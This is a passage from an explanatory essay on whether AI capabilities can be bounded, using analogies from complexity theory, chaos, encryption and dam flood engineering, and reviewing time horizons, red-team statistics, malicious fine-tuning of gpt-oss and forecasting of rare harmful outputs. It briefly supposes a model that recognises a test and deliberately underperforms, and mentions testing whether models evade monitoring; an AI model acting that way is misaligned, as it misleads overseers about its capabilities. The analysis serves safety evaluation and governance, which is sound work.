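Hardness results usually concern the worst case, meaning the most difficult problem of a given size. A method can fail badly on a few strange inputs and still work on nearly all the ones that matter. Fortnow notes that even if P ≠ NP, existing programs could "work just fine on the problems we actually care about", and that P = NP could be true with a method too slow for anyone to use.

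*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay about this argument, gives two examples from the problem of finding the shortest tour through a set of points. Researchers have found the shortest tour through 85,900 points, even though the best methods guaranteed to find it take about 2ⁿ steps for n points. By 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. A route that close to the shortest would be good enough for a delivery company, and presumably for someone planning a crime.

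The essay is partly a reply to the writer Ramez Naam, who used hardness to argue that AI could not rapidly improve itself. In his example, the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The successor would be about 70% as intelligent as the system that designed it, so the process would stall.

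Naam's arithmetic is right, but he assumes the squared relationship and keeps the amount of computing fixed, when a developer could give the system more chips or more time. He may still be right that each improvement gets harder to find, but how much harder has to be measured, since no theorem gives the answer.

A more basic problem with using computational hardness as a ceiling is that it applies equally to people and machines, so it limits how good either can be but not the gap between them. Aaronson, whom the essay quotes, writes that robots would not need to solve every NP problem quickly to defeat humanity, but would only need better rules of thumb than people have.

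Some problems are hard in practice as well as in theory, and approximation doesn't always help. One example is splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible number. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. That would limit what an AI system could guarantee for every network, but a program could still find 99% of the best possible number on an ordinary one.

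### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future. If errors double at a steady rate, more accurate measurement extends the forecast by

extra time = doubling time × log₂(improvement in accuracy)

Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days.

| Improvement in measurement | Extra forecast range |
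|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 days |
| 10 times | 6.6 days |
| 1,000 times | 20 days |
| 1 million times | 40 days |

Extending the forecast by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as accurate. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small features such as individual clouds grow much faster than errors in large weather systems. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this could limit detailed forecasts to a few weeks however good the measurements became.

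This limit meets the four conditions better than most of the others. Scientists can measure how quickly errors grow, at least in some systems, and that rate doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill. A more capable AI system could learn the physics better and extract more from the measurements, but it would still lack information about the present that nobody had collected.

A limit on predicting chaotic systems would rule out a plan that depends on knowing the exact weather on a particular day next year, and perhaps one that depends on predicting a long chain of individual human reactions. Few dangerous plans need such predictions. Someone releasing a pathogen, for example, doesn't have to predict who will catch it. A forum commenter called lazygraduatestudent, who says they study complexity theory, thinks AI might never predict chaotic systems really well but could still kill everyone.

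People can also act in a chaotic world without predicting it. Nobody can predict which way a broom balanced on its end will fall, but anyone can learn to keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand. *Complexity no Bar to AI* cites the physicist Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann's hope to predict stable processes and control unstable ones. An AI system that can observe and respond needs to predict only as far ahead as its next correction.

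### Where a limit does size a safeguard

Engineers can use the energy limit to choose the length of an encryption key. A random 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. An attacker who guesses would have to try half of them on average. If each guess erases just one bit at room temperature, the search takes about 2×10⁵⁶ joules, more than a trillion times the energy that the Sun will give out in its lifetime. Greater intelligence doesn't help with guessing, because a random key has no pattern to find.

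This argument works because we know exactly how the chance of success depends on the amount of computation. Each guess has the same small chance of being right, so limiting the number of guesses also limits the chance of breaking in. The same reasoning applies to a door with a random six-digit code that allows only five attempts. Any guesser, however capable, has a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening it.

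The limit applies only to guessing the key. Even then, a reversible computer could in theory avoid the energy limit, and a quantum computer could find the key in about 2¹²⁸ steps. A flaw in the cipher might make guessing unnecessary, and for most ciphers the absence of such a flaw is another unproved hardness assumption. Attackers also have easier options. *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes how the US National Security Agency got round encryption by intercepting computers in the post to plant bugs in them, and by stealing private keys. An attacker might use a capable AI system to trick an employee into handing over the key, and a longer key would not make that less likely to work.

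## Can a maximum for AI be estimated from what models have done so far?

Past results can support a rough forecast of what AI models will do in a few months, but not a maximum. The procedure meteorologists use to estimate maximum rainfall carries over in outline. The best test results on record replace the storm catalogue. Transposition becomes inferring from one kind of task what a model could do on another, and maximization becomes scaling up a result to allow for elicitation methods nobody has tried yet. Each step has weaker support than it does for rain, and the record goes out of date within months.

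### The catalogue

Time horizons are the closest thing AI has to a storm catalogue with a single scale. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

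These figures are less precise than they look. In January, METR (2026) put the upper confidence limit for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, at 2.3 times the estimate. METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but it could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler had no data to check this.

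Equal multiples of the time horizon also aren't equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Difficulty could level off again above 27 hours, and a model that reached that range would appear to improve suddenly. Checking this is expensive, because timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of work.

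Pooling results from many AI models helps much less than pooling storms from many basins, because a handful of companies train most of the leading models with similar methods and data. If all of these companies have missed the same technique, looking at more of their models won't reveal it.

### Moving a result to another task

A meteorologist deciding how far to move a storm can use mountains as a boundary. For AI, the best candidate for a boundary is probably the line between tasks whose answers a computer can check and tasks whose answers it can't. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, because software can check the attempts.

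Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons transfer very badly to real work. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's.

Even if Naam is right about ordinary work, a company shouldn't divide its estimate by 33 before designing safeguards. Attackers can choose the tasks that models are good at. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out quickly whether an attempt worked, so hacking may resemble the benchmark tasks more than most office work does.

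Deciding how far a result transfers requires some account of what the test measures. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that evaluators should state one explicitly. Most simply average a model's scores, which treats every question as equally informative. One alternative, item response theory, comes from human testing:

P(correct) = σ(a × θ − b)

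Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how strongly the question depends on that ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A tester could estimate θ from one set of tasks and use it to predict results on another, if both depend on the same ability.

Jo and Wilson warn that AI models violate such theories' assumption that errors are random. Rewording a question can shift a model's performance systematically. They also found that the same benchmark results can be interpreted differently depending on the theory used.

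A good theory of this kind would make transposition much easier to defend, but it wouldn't give a maximum. If a model answers every question correctly, the best-fitting value of θ is infinite. The test can't rule out any higher ability, for much the same reason that an earthquake catalogue usually can't rule out a larger earthquake.

### Scaling up for untried elicitation

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It starts from METR's 27 hours, multiplies them by an invented factor of 2 to allow for better prompting and tools than METR used, and extends the trend by six months, which might be the time until a company's next safety review.

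| Step | Factor | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best public result, November 2026 | | 27 hours |
| Elicitation nobody has tried (invented) | 2 | 54 hours |
| Six months, doubling every 3.6 months | 2^(6/3.6) = 3.175 | 171 hours |

The answer is about a month of full-time work. It covers only software tasks like METR's, since the calculation leaves out transposition.

Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, as moisture maximization does for moisture and updrafts. The product could easily be too high or too low. METR's trend presumably already includes some improvement in elicitation, because testers' tools and methods improved along with the models. If the invented factor of 2 is just the improvement that the next six months would bring anyway, the calculation counts it twice. But stronger models may benefit more from good tools, which would make the product too low.

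| Relation between the factors | Calculation | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| The trend already includes the elicitation gain | 27 × 3.175 | 86 hours |
| The factors are independent | 27 × 2 × 3.175 | 171 hours |
| Stronger models gain twice as much from elicitation | 27 × 4 × 3.175 | 343 hours |

The result varies fourfold even if the factor of 2 is held fixed, and that factor is the weakest part of the calculation. Elicitation has no equivalent of a record dew point, so a tester who preferred a factor of 5 would be hard to refute.

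A 50% time horizon isn't a maximum either. Suppose a model with a horizon of 27 hours also completes one in five of the tasks that take people 135 hours. Someone who could make ten independent attempts at one of these longer tasks, and could tell which attempt had worked, would succeed about 89% of the time.

### What failed attempts show

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Doing something dangerous in a test proves that the model is capable of it, but a failure may only mean that the tester didn't find the right prompt or tools.

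Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts many of the criticisms of safety tests but rejects the conclusion that they are nearly worthless. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who sees no harmful answers in n trials can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Hanks and colleagues applied the same arithmetic to the undamaged rock at Yucca Mountain.

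| Trials with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | About 1 in a million |

Trials without a failure are good evidence against common failures but poor evidence against rare ones. A model that passed 10,000 trials could still fail 300 times in a million similar requests. Kaur also considers a tester who initially thinks failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are equally likely. After seeing no failures in 520 trials, the tester should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%.

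Better attacks provide more evidence of safety than extra prompts. In one of Kaur's invented examples, an attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the attack fails once, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean trials on an ordinary benchmark used to distinguish a model failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The 90% figure is hard to determine for a capability that no model has yet shown, because there are no dangerous models to try the attack on.

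The 3/n rule also fails if the trials are not independent. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms may do so every time, so 10,000 clean trials could provide little more evidence than one.

Most importantly, the rule bounds a model's failure rate under only one testing procedure. Kaur finds that a clean result, however many trials it covers, is almost no evidence about whether any procedure could make a model produce a rare harmful output. Kaur's view on upper bounds is therefore close to Barnett and Thiergart's. Redwood Research is more hopeful about extrapolating to an upper bound.

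### Training a model to its worst case

OpenAI came closest to maximization in practice in August 2025, before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss. Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so the company could not rely on the refusals it had trained into gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe "malicious fine-tuning", in which they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could.

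For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and used reinforcement learning to train the model on them with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they let the model write and run code, and trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text.

The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level in both areas. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the state of the art. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

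This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it doesn't depend on the model's refusals and includes training that an attacker might do. Few attackers have OpenAI's expertise or computing power, so the result is probably a reasonable estimate of what most of them could have achieved soon after release.

The estimate still isn't an upper bound. The experiment shows only the worst that one team managed with the methods of mid-2025, just as the storm catalogue shows only the most efficient storms that surveyors happened to record. OpenAI can't recall the model now that people have copies, so the estimate has to hold against every training method that anyone invents later. The conclusion also depended on comparisons with other models, which can show that a release adds little to existing risk but are much less useful for estimating the total risk.

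### Forecasting rare answers

Testers can't try every prompt that millions of people will write, so they can instead check whether the danger of the worst prompt in a collection increases in a regular way as the collection grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this pattern to forecast rare failures from small tests in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A model's answers vary, so a prompt that fails once may work on the thousandth try. Jones and colleagues define a prompt's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. They convert p to a score:

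score = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores in the test, fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extend it. Extreme value analysis, which hydrologists use for floods, gives a reason to expect the line to be roughly straight. If it is, −log p for the best prompt shrinks by the same proportion (a third, in this illustration) each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

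| Number of prompts | Chance that the best prompt works on one try |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 1 million | About 1 in 60 |

A tester who tried each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, using two of Anthropic's Claude models and the base versions of both. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce the instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% were that close.

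This is good by the standards of extreme rainfall estimates, but some of the errors were very large. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3,000-fold on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error for a developer. A simpler method, which fitted a lognormal curve to all the prompts, underestimated it 72% of the time.

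The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt, but real attackers share what works and improve on it. For efficiency, most experiments measured the chance that a model would produce a particular sentence or keyword, which is only a proxy for useful instructions.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) studied what happens when someone asks a model the same question many times. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five open-weight models, without tricks to get round the models' safety training. The table compares each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 random ones.

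| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one try | With at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another AI model judged which answers were harmful, and even rare errors by the judge add up over 10,000 tries at each request. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of safe requests would appear to produce at least one harmful answer. Olmo's figure was 17.9%, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged harmless answers less often than that, at least among Olmo's answers.

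Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then sampled from the altered model and corrected for the change by counting an answer that was 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original as a thousandth of an answer. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples could be enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

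They also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability by several factors of ten, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to another. Estimates across a set of requests worked better, and combining them with extreme value analysis accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on requests outside the set.

Both methods estimate how often one finished model misbehaves on a known kind of request, not how capable models can become. The highest possible result is 100%, which would mean that some prompt always gets a harmful answer. A weak model might always give useless instructions for a weapon, while a strong one might give excellent instructions once in a million tries. The tester has to start again when the company trains a new model.

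### A baseline that moves

Climate change slowly makes old rainfall records less useful for estimating future storms. AI test results go out of date much faster, and the pace of AI progress can change abruptly.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, analyses the figures, which cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The new rate is seven times as fast, so nine months brought as much improvement as the old trend would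 have brought in more than five years.

Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should have slowed instead. Under these laws, each tenfold increase in computation removes a fixed share of the remaining removable loss. Suppose the removable loss is 0.4 and a developer adds enough computation each year to remove a quarter of what is left. The loss would fall by 0.1 in the first year, 0.075 in the second and 0.056 in the third. An analyst who relied on both the earlier trend and these laws in 2025 would have made a confident but wrong forecast for 2026.

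The break may partly reflect how OpenAI measured the loss. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, which could hide some progress if the figures don't correct for it. The sample of code was also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the post's author doubts it.

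gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, accepts the figures but argues that they arose because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the recent rate may not last, but extrapolating from the record is no safer. A fault can also build up strain for years and release it suddenly, and an earthquake catalogue from the quiet period gives little indication of how much strain is stored.

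Loss is also an incomplete measure of what models can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A limit on loss would not have distinguished between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, for example. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the two models had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

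Loss can also improve without a matching gain in measured capability. Two indexes of overall capability show no break to match the one in the loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on a METR research note. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs. If that is right, the full benefit of better pretraining may not appear until developers teach the newer models to use long outputs better, and earlier tests would understate what those models can do.

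## If no natural limit can be found, what could take its place?

Dam agencies have faced this problem with floods, and many now estimate the risk instead of looking for a maximum. AI companies could try the same. They could also set a maximum that applies for only a few months, agree to limit how capable they make their models, or design each deployment to limit the damage if a model is more capable than expected. Risk estimates are probably the weakest option for AI at present, because nobody can supply most of the probabilities. Limits on access and designs that tolerate a bad estimate look more useful, since they depend much less on accurate forecasts.

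### Estimating the risk

According to the National Academies committee, the Bureau of Reclamation, the Army Corps of Engineers, FERC and the Tennessee Valley Authority have moved over the past two decades to what they call risk-informed decisions. As in FERC's earthquake calculations, they combine a hazard curve with the chance that the dam fails and the number of deaths that would follow, instead of relying only on standards such as the probable maximum flood (PMF). The figures below are for an imaginary dam.

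| AEP of the flood | Annual chance of a flood in this range | Chance the dam fails | Deaths if it fails | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.00009 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 | 5% | 200 | 0.0009 |
| Rarer than 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 50% | 300 | 0.0015 |

The rows add up to an average of about 0.0025 deaths a year. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's guidelines, the case for reducing the risk gets stronger as this average rises above 0.001, so the owner would probably have to act. If a bigger spillway cut the chance of failure to 0.5% in the second row and 10% in the third, the average would fall to about 0.0005. The owner could compare that reduction with the cost of the spillway, or with what the same money would achieve at another dam.

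The third row has no upper end, but the calculation still works because the valley's population limits the number of deaths. Even if every flood in that row destroyed the dam, the row would add at most 0.003 deaths a year. AI has no agreed equivalent of the valley's population. If the worst outcome is human extinction, which many researchers take seriously, even a tiny probability in the last row could add more to the total than all the rows above it.

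*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines whether AI companies could use risk thresholds like those used in other industries. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. In US aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

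Koessler and her colleagues consider risk thresholds the best basis for decisions in theory, but found AI risk estimates "highly unreliable". They therefore recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, the levels of ability that require stronger safeguards, and use risk thresholds to help set them. They also warn that a risk threshold gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates. Dam owners have the same incentive with estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP).

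### Where the rates would come from

Aviation engineers calculate a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from the failure records of parts and from a design in which no single fault can cause a catastrophe. They can't establish it by flying alone, because 95% confidence would take about 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure, or 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously.

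In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer points out that industrial risk assessors usually have years or decades of records and detailed models of how accidents happen, while AI developers have little beyond benchmarks. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its safeguards.

A company could still try to build an estimate from parts. Suppose ten groups a year seriously attempt some catastrophic crime, one in ten uses the company's model, the safeguards fail one time in 20, and the model's help then makes the difference one time in 100. The annual rate is

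10 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or 1 in 2,000. I've invented all four inputs, and a company could measure only the third at all well. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 25. This is a wider range than the one at Whittier Narrows Dam, where the uncertainty already covered nearly a factor of 1,000.

Companies can measure frequent, minor harms much better than catastrophic ones. A popular model has enough users for a company to measure how often people attempt fraud with it, and reports of near misses are accumulating. But extrapolating from these to a catastrophe is difficult in the same way as extrapolating from moderate earthquakes to the largest one.

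Physicists can sometimes calculate the probability of an event without a record of past cases. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave if the chance was above 3 in a million. The scientists understood the relevant physical laws well enough to calculate that chance. In a 2023 survey cited by MIRI, AI experts gave a median chance of human extinction from AI of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Those figures are opinions and aren't based on a comparable calculation.

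In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) similarly object that safety cases for AI tend to treat a model as safe because its developer tested it before release and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and tests only provide supporting evidence. The criticism seems right but is hard to act on, because engineers know why an engine works, whereas AI developers only partly understand how training produces a model's abilities.

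### A maximum that expires

An AI company could set a capability bound for a few months and then renew it, just as seismologists can estimate the largest earthquake of the next 50 years.

The United States last updated its national PMP rainfall estimates between the 1970s and the 1990s, and a federal statute, 15 U.S.C. 8562, now requires an update at least every ten years. That is reasonably often for rain. If the world warms by a quarter of a degree in a decade and air holds 7% more moisture per degree, the maximum moisture rises by about 2% between updates. By comparison, an AI time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 2% in three days.

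The table shows how long a safety margin would last on that trend, and how much of that time would remain after a two-month review.

| Margin above the measured time horizon | Time until the trend uses it up | Time left after the review |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 1.6 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 10 times | 12 months | 10 months |

If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the twofold margin would run out before the review finished, so a company should also renew the bound early whenever test results rise faster than expected.

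These figures apply to a developer's newest models. A finished model improves only as people find better prompts, tools and ways to retrain it, so the same margin should last longer. But an expiry date is of little use for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the copies.

If a review is late, an AI company could let permission to run the model lapse until someone renews the bound. Engineers did the opposite with the old PMP values, which they kept using for decades because nothing replaced them. The reviews would have to begin before release, since companies use new models internally first. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days after training before using their most advanced internal models for AI research. This delay would at least leave time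 for a review.

### Agreeing on a limit

AI developers decide how much computation to use, what tools to give a model and who can use it, whereas nobody decides how much it rains. Developers could therefore create a limit where nature doesn't provide one.

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

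The suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ log p]

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss.

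Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as expecting further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, although he doesn't know what they will be. If log-perplexity kept falling at the recent rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's models would cross that range in about seven weeks. The first proposed limit would hold until developers reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI behaviour.

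Comparing perplexity between companies requires some care because their models can split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give a word a probability of 1/16. A model that treats the word as one token has a perplexity of 16 on it, while one that splits it into two tokens, each with a probability of 1/4, has a perplexity of 4. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which makes their perplexity look lower. Measuring the loss per character instead fixes this fairly easily.

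### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomed shared measures, but argued that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning, and that limiting it could push companies to rely on reinforcement learning even more. Faisal reports the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
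| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concluded that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound", which is a serious problem for using it as a maximum. He would combine a capability score taken after all training with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results.

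*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that companies could also game a limit on perplexity. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

A more important objection is that researchers would keep finding better algorithms while the limit was in force. If software improves tenfold a year, six months of unused progress would be a roughly threefold improvement, which a company could apply at once if the limit ended or someone broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because a delay is valuable and companies could improve an imperfect standard later. They would like it more if it also restricted research on algorithms.

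Governments could impose limits too. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and on the current trend time horizons would grow 32-fold in that time.

### Does a cap on computation bound capability?

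A cap on training computation is easier to define than a cap on capability, and regulators already use computation to decide which models need scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Training computation is an imperfect measure of capability because better algorithms get more from the same amount. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish said that much of the recent improvement came from algorithms and that a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June.

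Epoch AI's best estimate is that software improves tenfold a year, so lowering a compute cap tenfold would offset about one year of software progress. The table shows how far a regulator would have to lower a cap of 10²⁶ to hold effective compute constant, using that estimate and both ends of Epoch's range.

| Yearly gain from software | Cap after one year | Cap after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5×10²⁵ | 1.25×10²⁵ |
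| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²³ |
| 50 times | 2×10²⁴ | 8×10²⁰ |

About 100 AI chips, each doing 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, could do 10²³ operations in a month. A regulator can track a few enormous data centres, but would struggle to find every group of 100 chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that Anthropic's figures are bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computation. A commenter replies that McCandlish was describing most of the year's models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

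A fixed cap on training computation therefore doesn't bound capability for long. It can still slow progress, and a cap on all of a company's computation would also limit how many model copies and experiments the company could run. One commenter on Davidmanheim's post prefers computation caps to perplexity limits partly because restricting only finished models lets research on algorithms continue.

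Limits on access can be firmer. If a bank caps an AI agent's spending from an account at $500, the agent can't spend $5,000 from that account, however capable it becomes. This cap limits one kind of damage without limiting capability, which is often what a safeguard designer needs. It won't stop the agent from persuading a person to spend the money instead.

### Designing for a larger flood

Dam designers also prepare for floods larger than the design event. One precaution is freeboard, the height left between the highest expected water level and the top of the dam. The flow over a simple spillway without gates is

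flow = C × L × H^(3/2)

where C is a constant that depends on its shape, L is its length and H is the height of the water above its crest. If the design flood rises 3 m above the crest and the dam has another 2 m of freeboard, the spillway can pass (5/3)^1.5, or about 2.15 times, the design flow before water reaches the top. Designers want some of that height for waves, so the real reserve is smaller. But the flow increases automatically as the water rises, without electricity or an operator.

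Some dams also have a fuse plug, a section of embankment that washes away at a chosen water level. This floods some land but saves the main dam. If the main dam still fails, warnings and evacuation plans can save most of the people downstream.

An equivalent standard would require an AI company to assume that its model is more capable than the tests showed and that a safeguard has failed, and then to show that the harm would still be limited.

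| At a dam | In an AI deployment |
|---|---|
| A spillway passes more water as the reservoir rises | Automatic limits tighten as suspicious activity increases |
| Freeboard leaves room for a higher flood | The model gets fewer permissions than its tests would justify |
| A fuse plug gives way before the main dam | The company shuts off a risky feature and keeps the rest running |
| Warnings and evacuation reduce deaths | Logs, backups and emergency plans help people detect and undo the damage |

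Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, make a similar case from their experience with aircraft and other critical systems. They argue for defence in depth, where separate components catch the failures of a component that engineers can't fully trust, and for planning recovery as well as prevention. None of the company or national AI safety frameworks they examined mentioned these methods. The frameworks relied on weak tests and on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

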